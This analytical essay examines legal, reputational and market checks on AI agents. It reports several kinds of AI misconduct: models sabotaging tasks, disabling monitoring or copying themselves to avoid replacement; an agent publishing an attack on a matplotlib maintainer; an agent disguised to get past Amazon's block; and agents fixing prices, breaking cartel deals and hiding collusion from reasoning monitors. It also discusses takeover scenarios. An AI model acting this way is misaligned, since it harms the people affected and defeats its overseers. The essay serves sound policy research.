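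A gain of 3 looks trivial beside the 5,000 from a successful attack, but trade can continue for as long as both sides survive. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001. Salib and Goldstein therefore replace the first game with this one:

| | Humans attack | Humans keep trading |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI keeps trading** | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

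Peaceful trade is now the best outcome for both humans and the AI system, and neither side gains if it alone abandons trade. Mutual attack is still possible, because a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help by signalling that humans intend to trade.

They leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally mean only that more exchanges were needed. This is too optimistic. If each exchange is worth a fixed fraction d of the one before, an endless series of them is worth 3 ÷ (1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. Below that, no number of exchanges is enough. The frequency of trade therefore matters. With one exchange a day, the AI could discount the future by almost 20% a year and still prefer trade, but with one exchange a year it could discount by only 0.06%.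 The proposal therefore depends on people and AIs doing business with each other every day, because a few large bargains would not be enough.

Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims historically traded have had less religious conflict in modern times. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who were given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general mechanism, but an AI system might differ from these groups because it could expect to do without human labour permanently or to copy itself a million times.

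### How strong the AI can be

Salib accepted two limits in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. The AI must not be too weak, because people can switch off a weak system without fear of retaliation. His example was GPT-4, which could do nothing about OpenAI putting it into storage. The AI also must not be so strong that it has little to lose from a war. When Filan suggested that reputation might replace contracts, Salib answered that in a complex economy reputation itself builds on law.

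A calculation in Salib and Goldstein's article shows why both sides can prefer peace to a destructive war. If war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, each expects 40%, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gives them more. But that peace could be very unequal. Suppose the AI has a 95% chance of winning and war would destroy only 2% of resources. The AI then expects about 93% from fighting and people expect about 5%, so any peaceful split that both prefer leaves people with less than 7%.

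It also depends on people continuing to offer something the AI wants. Salib and Goldstein expect machines eventually to do every valuable task more efficiently than people, so they rely on comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to do a task. They imagine a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could complete her tax return in half an hour. She still pays a slower accountant $300 to do it, because the half hour is worth $500 to her. Similarly, an AI that wanted to discover prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its computer chips for mathematics.

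This works if the AI's scarcest resource is something people do not need, such as advanced chips. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of it might do better to seize the power supply and let people starve. They reply that a more capable AI might end the shortage, for instance by helping to build fusion reactors. Even if it did, the next scarce resource could be land or water. Comparative advantage implies only that some trade is worthwhile, and the wage may be too low to live on.

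The prospect of human obsolescence could undermine cooperation before people actually become obsolete. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation in their model depends on the game having no fixed number of rounds. If both sides knew which round would be the last, each would want to attack in that round. Expecting this, each would want to attack one round earlier, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation in every round before that. An AI that could predict roughly when people would stop being useful would be in a similar position.

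Owning property could also make a moderately strong AI much stronger. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AIs any right to copy or improve themselves freely, and forbid them to buy weapons or political influence. Penalties would depend on how far a violation moved the system towards being ungovernable, even if the violation had not yet harmed anyone. The reasoning is the same as for Weil's punitive damages, and courts would find the risk just as hard to estimate.

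### Which AI did it?

Before a court can take an AI's money, it has to identify the AI. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 that lets an AI assistant speed up its internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents to examine nearby networks. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the household has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the AI that approved the connection.

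An investigator might count all the copies of an AI system as one AI because they began identical, or as many because each had its own task and memory. The choice affects deterrence, because if one copy commits fraud and a court seizes another copy's budget, the first loses nothing unless the two share a goal. Even when the court finds a responsible human, it may not be able to deter the next fraud, because AI agents make many decisions that nobody reviews.

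Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which people would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. Each A-corp would have a digital certificate, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried that certificate. An AI manager could give other AIs narrower permissions, such as reading emails but not sending money, or making purchases of up to $100. A public registry would let a seller check instantly whether an agent had authority to buy.

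The certificate would lead investigators to a human owner. Arbel and colleagues rely on self-interest to decide which AIs count as one actor. Any AI needs money and computing power to achieve its goals, so an AI managing an A-corp would avoid giving control of the company's assets to another AI that might spend them on different goals. A-corps that chose badly would waste their resources and fail. The survivors should behave like single actors with consistent goals, however many AI copies they contain, so a fine on the company would hurt the AIs that controlled it.

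Registration would have to be compulsory. Businesses could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, but that would not protect a pedestrian hit by an unregistered delivery robot. Criminals might also prefer agents that nobody can trace, and other businesses might prefer not to check whether an agent is registered. Arbel and colleagues would require both agents and the businesses that deal with them to use the registry, much as banks must check their customers' identities. Registration would not solve the judgment-proof problem. A new A-corp with $1,000 could cause $1 million of damage, so A-corps would also need insurance or a minimum amount of capital.

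The A-corp might also help a misaligned system that behaved perfectly for years while building up money and computing power, then turned on people once it was strong enough to win. Arbel and colleagues reply that such a system would seek resources anyway, and would do it less visibly without A-corps. Assets held in a registered company can be inspected and confiscated. A legal route to wealth also makes rebellion less attractive, and other A-corps that profit from the legal order would have reason to defend it.

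The point about visibility is persuasive, but a court would have no grounds for confiscation if the system obeyed every law until the last moment. Other A-corps would be less likely to intervene if many of them ran on the same model, since copies that share a goal might join the rebellion. Arbel and colleagues do not claim that A-corps alone would solve misalignment. Capping the computing power each A-corp could hold would address the danger more directly, because it would not depend on detecting bad intentions.

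### Penalties and the off switch

All of this assumes that an AI would act to keep what it owned. Today's agents do not value money by default, and Kolt warns that making them value it could put their interests in conflict with their users'. Valuing money would also give agents a reason to resist shutdown, because they can't use what they own once they are shut down.

Arbel and colleagues answer that penalties can work on a system without fear or desire, since losing resources hinders any system that pursues a goal. On this view, developers would not have to make the system care about money. But Salib and Goldstein point out that such a system already has a reason to avoid shutdown, since it cannot achieve its goal once it is off. They cite experiments in which researchers told versions of Claude and GPT-4 that a system with different goals would replace them. Some of the models responded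 by making deliberate mistakes, trying to disable their monitoring or trying to copy themselves elsewhere.

Kolt's warning therefore applies most clearly to agents that have no lasting goals, because making them punishable would create a new danger. A system that already pursues a goal for months has a motive to resist anyway, and owning property mainly changes how it can resist. A rich system could hire lawyers, pay for computers in another country or offer its operator money to leave it running.

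Salib and Goldstein's proposal would also restrict the people who can shut an AI down. They want humans to keep at least an unreliable way to do so, because it makes an attack riskier for the AI. But they want an AI to be able to sue anyone who destroys it intentionally or recklessly, since otherwise every contract offered to it would come with a threat of destruction. They expect people to agree to override these rights after an AI has done something frightening, such as trying and failing to seize power. An operator with an ambiguous alarm and a few seconds to decide could not rely on such agreement, and might hesitate for fear of a lawsuit.

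## Reputation and the exclusion of AI agents from websites and projects

A website or software project can exclude an AI agent without going to court. Exclusion takes effect immediately and requires little effort, and the threat of it may make the agent or its operator behave better. For this to work, websites and projects must recognise the agent when it returns and tell each other what it did. They must also offer something it needs, such as customers, data or a place to publish.

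When the penalty is exclusion, S in the deterrence condition p × S > g is the value of the dealings the agent loses. Suppose an agent gains 30 by cheating a customer and would otherwise earn 2 from each honest deal. If it loses only that customer, who would have made five more deals, it loses 10 and cheating pays. If the customer warns others and the agent loses 50 deals, it loses 100, which is more than it gained.

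### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, has about 130 million downloads a month, according to a volunteer maintainer's post archived by Longterm Wiki. In February 2026 an AI agent with an account called MJ Rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software for operating agents on one's own computer. Its blog post *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026) describes a first attempt that mechanically replaced one function in 52 places and failed the project's automatic checks. The agent then narrowed the change to cases it had labelled safe. In its proposal, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the agent cited tests in which the new code ran 24% to 36% faster.

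The maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, closed the proposal. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions because volunteers have to review them. The project had also reserved this task for beginners. Writing the task description had taken him longer than making the change himself would have, and that effort is wasted on an agent that will not become a regular contributor.

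The agent searched for information about Shambaugh and published an 1,100-word attack on him, accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping. It then posted a link to the attack under the closed proposal (Willison, 2026). Another maintainer urged it to read the project's policy on AI. Shambaugh told it that the post was a "wholly inappropriate response", but also offered it some grace, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harm involving AI. The agent later published an apology, archived by Longterm Wiki, in which it admitted that it had "crossed a line".

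The agent lost almost nothing by being excluded. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone. The agent kept submitting code to other projects and blogging about it.

The agent had no reputation worth protecting, but it damaged the reputation of Shambaugh, who works under his real name and cannot replace that name. He estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post.

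### Who answered for the agent

The agent's operator eventually contacted Shambaugh anonymously. Shambaugh published the operator's account in a later post, now in the AI Incident Database's copy of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The operator described a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The operator usually guided the agent with messages of five to ten words, such as an instruction to reply to comments without asking. A file describing the agent's personality included the line "Don't stand down." When the agent reported criticism, the operator told it to act more professionally, then left it running for six days after the attack.

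Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. One of his reasons, from another instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that period. But the operator's story cannot be verified, and the odds are Shambaugh's own careful estimate as the target of the attack.

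The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing, which made it hard for a provider to notice the problem and cut off the customer. The database's entry, *Incident 1373*, identifies neither the operator nor the underlying model. Shambaugh found clues to the operator's location but chose not to publish them. He asked the operator to shut the agent down, and the account became inactive.

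The news site Ars Technica published an article about the attack with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. Ars retracted the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. The site's statement drew more than 1,300 comments. Shambaugh regards this as reputation working properly, since readers knew whom to blame and Ars needed their trust. By contrast, Rathbun's operator was anonymous and had no reputation to protect, and nobody could punish the agent itself.

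### Why cheap identities defeat exclusion

Even if every software project had banned MJ Rathbun, the operator could have opened a new account. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this problem in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001). In their model, members of a large population meet at random, choose whether to cooperate or cheat, and can change their names whenever they like.

Suppose a trader gains 30 by cheating and loses 5 by starting again under a new name, because customers trust a stranger slightly less. The trader can cheat, change its name and come out 25 ahead, or 250 ahead after doing this ten times. If it would lose 40 by starting again, it ends up 10 behind each time it cheats and is exposed, so it does better by being honest. Banning the old name for longer makes no difference, because the trader can always escape the ban by accepting the loss of 40. Exposure also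 has to be likely. The expected loss is 40 times the chance of exposure, which exceeds the gain of 30 only if that chance is above 75%.

A cheat who takes a new name loses trust only because people treat newcomers worse than established traders. If new traders earn 4 less than established ones on each of their first ten deals, a new name costs 40. Honest newcomers lose this too, so a thousand of them would lose 40,000 in total. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. They proved that, in a large population whose members occasionally make mistakes, no arrangement can sustain much more cooperation than this one.

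An entry fee of 40 would let people trust newcomers from the start, but it would keep out honest traders who expected to earn less than that. Some professions already have demanding entry requirements. Actuarial Review's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* notes that actuaries qualify through several years of exams. An actuary who lost that qualification could not replace it by opening a new account. The article supposes that the profession would quickly find and discipline anyone whose AI agents wrote exams or articles for them.

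Dues work less well against AI agents if they take the form of a waiting period. If a website makes new sellers wait ten weeks before handling large orders, an operator can open a hundred accounts on the same day and have them all ready ten weeks later. A fee or a period of lower earnings would be more effective, because the operator would bear it for every account.

A good record is also less informative when the agent behind it can change. Shambaugh describes agents as "ephemeral, editable" and points out that people can duplicate them endlessly. A seller who has traded honestly for five years will probably still be honest tomorrow, but an operator can replace an agent's model or rewrite its instructions overnight and keep the same account.

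### Whether AI agents shun cheats

AI agents increasingly deal with other agents, so they may have to pass on warnings themselves. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) tested whether language models would use information about one another's past behaviour. Each group had 12 agents, which started with 10 units each. In a round, one agent could give some of its units to another, which received twice the amount. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been before.

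After each generation, the richest half of the agents survived, and new agents replaced the rest after seeing the survivors' strategies. Over ten generations, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more generous and ended up richer, while groups running on GPT-4o did not. Both models are now old, but the result is a reason not to assume that every model will use reputations.

*Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren et al., 2025) studies gossip and exclusion in multi-agent systems (MASs). The agents judged one another from direct dealings and from what others told them, and could then connect with an agent or cut it off. Cooperation survived where it would otherwise have collapsed, and exploitative agents ended up isolated. But the agents preferred to share good news about others, which is a weakness because exclusion depends on sharing bad news.

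*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) let self-interested agents write free-form gossip about other agents they had met. The groups identified and ostracised cheats, including malicious agents that joined from outside. Models with stronger reasoning were more likely to cooperate only when it served their interests, while ordinary chat models often cooperated even when it did not. Reputation might therefore influence more capable agents more strongly, but those agents would also be better at noticing when they could cheat safely.

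These experiments show that language models can run a reputation system among agents that keep the same names. A harder test would let expelled agents return under new names. Gossip also gives agents a new way to do harm, because a group that acts on warnings may act on false ones. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh was also gossip, and it persuaded some readers.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

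When Amazon tried to exclude an AI agent from its site, it knew that Perplexity, a company best known for its AI search engine, was responsible for the agent. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place an order. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and in November 2025 it sued Perplexity in a federal court in San Francisco.

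Amazon claimed that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against entering computers without authorisation, and a similar Californian law. It alleged that Perplexity's assistant presented itself to Amazon's computers as an ordinary Google Chrome browser. Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025, and according to its complaint, Perplexity got round it with an update released within 24 hours. Perplexity replied that an assistant working for a customer should have the same access as the customer, and accused Amazon of wanting to keep shoppers in front of its advertisements.

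On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order made before trial, against Perplexity. She found that Amazon was likely to succeed because Perplexity had customers' permission to enter their password-protected accounts but not Amazon's. The federal appeals court had taken a similar view in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), where a company kept using Facebook accounts with their owners' consent after Facebook told it to stop.

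The injunction barred Comet's assistant from those accounts. Chesney delayed it for a week to let Perplexity appeal, and in mid-March the appeals court temporarily suspended it. The assistant could therefore still shop on Amazon more than four months after the company sued. The injunction was preliminary, so it did not settle whether Perplexity had broken the law.

By Amazon's account, Perplexity got past the technical barrier in one day, while the court took four months to order it to stop. But a court order can work where a technical barrier fails, because Perplexity has offices, investors and money to lose. The order would restrain the agent by restraining the company that makes it. An anonymous operator would be much harder for a court to restrain.

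Amazon also had commercial reasons to keep the assistant out. It sells advertising and has its own shopping assistants, so a rival's agent could cost it revenue even if that agent behaved perfectly. The threat of exclusion encourages good behaviour only if well-behaved agents can stay, because an agent that expects a ban however it acts has more reason to disguise itself.

### Whether reputation can work without law

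Filan argued in his interview with Salib that everyday trade already relies heavily on reputation. Someone had recently stolen his phone in Britain, and pursuing the matter there would have cost more than the phone was worth. Most purchases are also too small to justify going to court. But if an airline takes a customer's money and provides no flight, the customer can complain publicly, and the airline has a reason to avoid this because it wants other people to keep buying tickets. Credit ratings give lenders similar information about borrowers. Filan suggested that reputation could therefore support frequent small trades with AI systems, even without formal contracts.

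Salib agreed that the economy would work much worse without reputation, but argued that reputation depends on law. He imagined Apple with no legal protection. Customers could refuse to pay for large orders, anyone with the company's passwords could empty its accounts, and a stranger could demand 10,000 phones by threatening to burn down its headquarters. A good reputation would not help much against any of them. AI agents lack legal protection today, and the contract and property rights Salib proposes are meant to provide it.

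Salib accepted that some communities manage without the law, citing Robert Ellickson's book *Order Without Law*. Ellickson found that ranchers in a Californian county usually settled disputes over stray cattle through neighbourly give-and-take and gossip, even when the legal rule was different. But Salib argued that such communities are small and close-knit, and the same people deal with each other repeatedly. A buyer spending $6,000 on a home battery from an unfamiliar seller on Amazon can check the seller's ratings, but also relies on being able to sue if the battery never arrives.

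Filan guessed that his own informal arrangements, such as friends promising to come to an event, work about 80% of the time. That is enough for a social event, but if a business needs ten suppliers to deliver and each is independently 80% reliable, the chance that all ten deliver is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If each is 99.9% reliable, the chance is about 99%.

Salib's argument fits both cases. Amazon needed a court to enforce its exclusion, and matplotlib's volunteers had no practical way to pursue the person behind Rathbun. AI agents might deal with each other far more often than people do, which should make reputation work better, but only if each agent can be sure it is dealing with the same agent as last time.

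### Identifiers for AI agents

Kolt argues that making agents visible to those affected by them will take new technical and legal infrastructure. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes one part of it, an identifier for each running copy of a system, linked to information such as its past incidents and safety certificates. A shop could check an agent's record before accepting an order, and someone harmed by an agent could use the identifier to start looking for whoever was responsible.

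Some websites can already use digital signatures to check who runs an agent. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent signs each request to a website with the secret key, and the website uses the published key to confirm that the signature was made with the secret one. This makes impersonation difficult unless somebody steals the secret key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has signed its web requests in this way since 2025.

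A signature shows which operator sent a request, but not whether the agent will behave well. Operators also have little reason to identify themselves if websites use the information mainly to block them. Rathbun's website described it as an AI agent, which was one reason Shambaugh rejected its code. An agent posing as a student might have received patient advice on the same proposal. Websites that want honest identification would have to offer identified agents something in return, such as faster access or permission to place larger orders.

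In WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else*, physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin proposes making AI identities harder to replace. Each highly capable AI would have a registered name and a "Soul Kernel" stored in a particular piece of hardware, though the rest of the system could run anywhere. A customer or another AI could query the kernel and refuse to do business if it got no valid answer. A less capable AI would need a registered one to vouch for it.

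Brin proposes hardware because he expects clever AIs to learn to fake any identity that consists only of a code. He also expects people to be too slow to police such systems, so he would reward AIs for reporting each other's misconduct, perhaps with more memory or computing power. An AI that lost its kernel through a legal process would have to find another trusted host or become an outlaw. He admits he does not know whether the plan would work.

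In Friedman and Resnick's terms, the kernel raises the cost of a new identity, but how much depends on the hosts. If any company with a spare computer can issue a kernel for $100, an AI that gains $1,000 from a fraud can buy another. To prevent this, hosts would have to check each AI's history and lose their own standing when they vouched for a bad one. Friedman and Resnick suggested something stricter for people, a free pseudonym that its owner can never replace. An authority would check that each person received only one, and encryption would prevent the authority from linking the pseudonym to the person. This is much harder to apply to software, because the authority would first have to decide what counts as one AI.

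Registration also cannot control a copy that never registers. An open-weight model on a private computer can run without a kernel and will not answer queries. Businesses that check registration can refuse to lend it money or buy its goods, but the copy could steal an identity or pay a registered agent to act for it.

An unregistered copy that is only trying to do damage may need very little from anyone who checks registration. Rathbun needed a website to publish its attack, and an agent trying to break into computers might need only an internet connection. The companies that provide hosting, connections and computing power are therefore better placed than the people it harms to exclude such an agent. They would have to tell it apart from a human customer, perhaps by asking every customer to prove that they are a person. Even this check would not stop a copy running on its owner's computer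 under its owner's name.

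## Competition and collusion among AI agents that set prices

A customer can refuse to deal with a dishonest AI agent only if someone else offers the same service. Some writers hope that competition will do much more than provide this alternative. In their view, customers would leave an AI that treated them badly, rivals would expose its misconduct to win those customers, and systems of similar strength would prevent any one system from gaining decisive power. Hanson's argument from companies assumes many such rivals.

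In his WIRED essay, Brin argues that only competition among the powerful has ever restrained them. Markets, courts and science set rivals such as companies and lawyers against each other, and he would do the same with AIs of roughly equal strength. He thinks rival AIs, unlike human regulators, would improve along with the systems they watched. If one AI manipulated people, equally persuasive AIs would have a reason to expose it.

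Competition works as a control only if rivals would rather take each other's customers than share them. Pricing should be an easy case, because customers see and pay the price themselves, and economists can calculate what it would be if the sellers competed.

### When two sellers keep a high price

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use a simulated market with two sellers of similar products. Each unit costs a seller 1. If the sellers charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

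q₁ = 100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

where the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy from neither. The competitive price is about 1.47. At that price neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price alone, and each earns about 22.3. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge about 1.92, and each would then earn 33.75.

Suppose both charge 1.92 and one of them considers cheating. Its best price for a single period is about 1.66, which raises its sales from 37 units to 62 and its profit to 41. It gains 7.25. If the other seller responds by charging 1.47 for ever, the cheat then loses 11.45 in every later period. If it values each period's profit at a fraction d of the one before, it keeps the high price when

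7.25 ≤ 11.45 × d ÷ (1 − d)

which is true if d is at least 0.39. Even a rather impatient seller would therefore leave the price alone.

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If the other seller took ten periods to notice, d would have to be at least 0.91. Software that checks a rival's prices every few minutes removes this delay, so visible prices, which help customers compare shops, also help sellers keep those prices high.

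More sellers also make cheating more tempting. If n sellers offer identical products, each gets 1/n of the monopoly profit, but one that slightly undercuts the rest can take almost all of it for one period. The high price then lasts only if d, the weight a seller gives to the next period's profit relative to this period's, is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten. But a seller that changes its price every hour hardly discounts the next hour's profit, so even ten patient agents could meet this condition.

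The sellers in this example never make an agreement. Each avoids cutting its price because it expects a loss if it does, and deterrence relies on the same response. An AI that responds sensibly to threats of punishment is easier for a court to restrain but also better suited to a cartel.

### What happened when AI agents set the prices

Emilio Calvano and colleagues tested this with an older kind of AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). Their sellers used Q-learning, which tries different actions and gradually favours those that have been profitable. Without being told to collude, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts with cuts of their own, then gradually returned to the high price. Fish and colleagues note that critics doubted firms would use such programs, because the programs needed long and costly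 training and competitors could easily exploit them.

Language models do not need this training. Fish and colleagues gave each seller a GPT-4 agent that set its price in each of 300 periods. The agents saw recent prices and their own sales and profits, and could leave notes for themselves but not communicate with each other. Their instructions asked them to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

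Fish and colleagues ran each of two versions of the instructions 21 times. One version repeated that profit was important, and the other included a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the profit version led to much higher prices and near-monopoly profits. In February 2026 they ran the profit version another 21 times with GPT-5.2. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods.

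| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive level** | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| **GPT-4, told that lower prices sell more** | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| **GPT-5.2, told to focus on profit** | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| **Monopoly level** | 1.92 | 33.75 |

The GPT-5.2 agents charged more than the GPT-4 agents in the table but earned less. Under the demand formula, two sellers that both charged 1.79 would have earned about 32.5 each. The GPT-5.2 agents' lower profits suggest that they often charged different prices from each other or went above the monopoly price. Customers paid high prices even though the agents were not a very efficient cartel.

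Concern about price wars explains part of the result. Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, this raised prices by 0.039, about 5% of a monopolist's markup. Notes recommending undercutting lowered prices by about the same amount. These effects are small, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' own plans mentioned a price war.

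The agents' punishments were also mild. With the instructions about profit, a price cut of 0.26, the size of the cut in the worked example, would on average have been followed by a cut of less than 0.03 by the other seller in the next period. When Fish and colleagues told agents to prefer earlier profits, the average price was almost the same (1.685 instead of 1.689), although in theory impatient sellers should find it harder to collude. The agents may just have a habit of avoiding price cuts, and were probably not doing anything like the calculation above. Such a habit would be harder to remove by changing their incentives.

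New sellers are supposed to break up cartels. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) tested this in the same market with a newer model, GPT-6-Luna. In three of five markets, the sellers settled in a collusive range, with prices between roughly halfway to the monopoly level and 20% above it. In the other two, they charged more than a monopolist would. The researchers then ran each of the three colluding markets for ten more periods, once with the original pair and once with one seller replaced. The original pairs stayed in the collusive range in all 30 periods, but after a replacement both sellers were in it in only 9 of 30.

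The newcomers ended the collusion by raising prices, starting near the maximum price mentioned in their instructions, which was above the monopoly level. This pilot covered only five markets, but the result suggests that a cue in the instructions can produce high prices without any understanding between the sellers. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) therefore tests whether sellers enforce a high price, because enforcement defines collusion. It also cites work by Lee and Park in which monitoring the models' written reasoning failed to reveal the collusion.

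Collusion among pricing agents is awkward for competition law, which usually looks for an agreement. Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who asks ChatGPT whether it would lead him to collude, is told it would not, and then uses it to set prices that hurt his customers. They quote Daniel Glad of the U.S. Department of Justice, who warned companies in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A court could still punish the merchant, but he might not know he had anything to correct.

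### Open cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Agents that can talk to each other sometimes collude openly. The testing company Andon Labs has AI agents run simulated vending machines. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the solo version, in which an agent runs the business for a simulated year, with its score averaged over five runs. In the Arena version, according to TechFeed, several agents compete at the same location and can email each other, trade and send money.

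Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in the Arena and the price of bottled water rose to $3, Futurism reported. Anthropic's later model Opus 4.8 still took part in cartels, but less than earlier models had, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The improvement did not last with Claude Fable 5, which was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. In separate business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. It also planned to become a competitor's wholesale supplier to dictate the competitor's prices, which is closer to gathering power than to overcharging.

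In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at selling drinks, which all three bought for $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200.

An agent could gain a lot by cheating because the drinks were so similar. Suppose 90 customers divided equally among the three machines at $2.15. Each machine would make a profit of 30 × $0.65 = $19.50. If every customer moved to a machine charging $2.14, that machine would make 90 × $0.64 = $57.60. Each customer would save only one cent, so a cartel that breaks down in this way still protects customers poorly. The agent that broke the agreement also did not become more honest towards anybody else.

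These reports describe individual rounds of a game with simulated customers and no competition authority. They show what the agents will do when making money is the only goal. They are weaker evidence of how often a business would see such behaviour from an agent with ordinary instructions and oversight from a legal department.

### A written ban compared with monitored fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, added a simple regulator to a simulated market. Two firms sold the same two products and chose how much of each to make. The market then set the prices. Firms can collude in such a market by dividing the products between them. Small models from OpenAI, Google and xAI ran the firms, in three pairs of the same model and three mixed pairs, with 90 runs under each set of rules.

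Without rules, half the runs ended in severe collusion. A written ban in the agents' instructions reduced this only to 44.4%, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents colluded more with the ban than without it. A system of monitoring and penalties reduced it to 5.6%. A program examined each firm's output for signs of collusion and could issue a warning, then a fine and finally a suspension. Fines began at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and could rise to 75% and then 100%.

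The same deterrence condition applies here as before. In the pricing example above, colluding brings in an extra 11.45 per period. A 35% fine on a profit of 33.75 is about 11.8, so it deters collusion only if the regulator catches at least 97% of offences. A 75% fine is about 25.3, so catching 46% is enough. The threat of a fine did not stop most agents from colluding, and the regulator warned or fined at least one agent in 81 of the 90 runs.

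This experiment is some evidence against the conclusion of *Law at the Speed of AI* that punishing an AI agent has no demonstrated effect on what it does next. The agents had no feelings or savings, but fines obstructed their goal, and they could read about the fines in their instructions. The experiment does not separate the effect of losing money from the effect of reading a notice each round that somebody is watching.

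The experiment also measured collusion by the same signs that the regulator punished, which were firms specialising in one product and dominating its market. Agents could have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high by some other means. Combined profits fell by 16%, but the fines themselves accounted for part of this fall. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues accept that agents might learn to satisfy fixed thresholds. Their regulator was also a program that the agents could not disable or bribe, and it is unclear whether any regulator would be as secure against a more powerful system.

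### Competition between the developers

The companies that train AI systems also compete, and this competition could stop any one of them from becoming too powerful to control. Epoch AI's count of how often the lead in AI capability has passed from one company to another suggests that no firm has kept a long lead, which supports Hanson's expectation of many rivals. However, a comparison of released models can miss a system that a developer keeps for its own use, and even a short lead matters if progress speeds up enough.

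The same competition makes it harder for a developer to pause. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a policy built around safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. If developers keep overtaking one another, Anthropic will rarely have such a lead.

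There is a reasonable case for the change. Suppose five developers each create a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year. If one of them stops, the total falls from about 4.9% to 3.9%, and its customers move to the other four. That developer would lose most of its business and remove only a fifth of the danger, or less if the others grew faster as a result. But all five can reason this way, and if they all do, nobody stops. A developer whose pledge holds only when it is comfortably ahead also gives its rivals little reason to make pledges of their own.

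Customers are unlikely to stop developers from cutting corners on safety testing. They notice when a model is slow or expensive, but they cannot easily tell whether a developer spent three months or three weeks looking for dangerous behaviour. The steamboat operators that Narayanan and Kapoor describe cut corners for the same reason.

### Would an AI fear its own successor?

Competition might also restrain an AI. The economist Joshua Gans argues in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018) that a system with a dangerous goal might refuse to create anything more powerful than itself. He starts with Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that wants only to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to do it. In Gans's model, a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. The paperclip AI starts with no power, so it has to acquire some before it can take anything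 from people.

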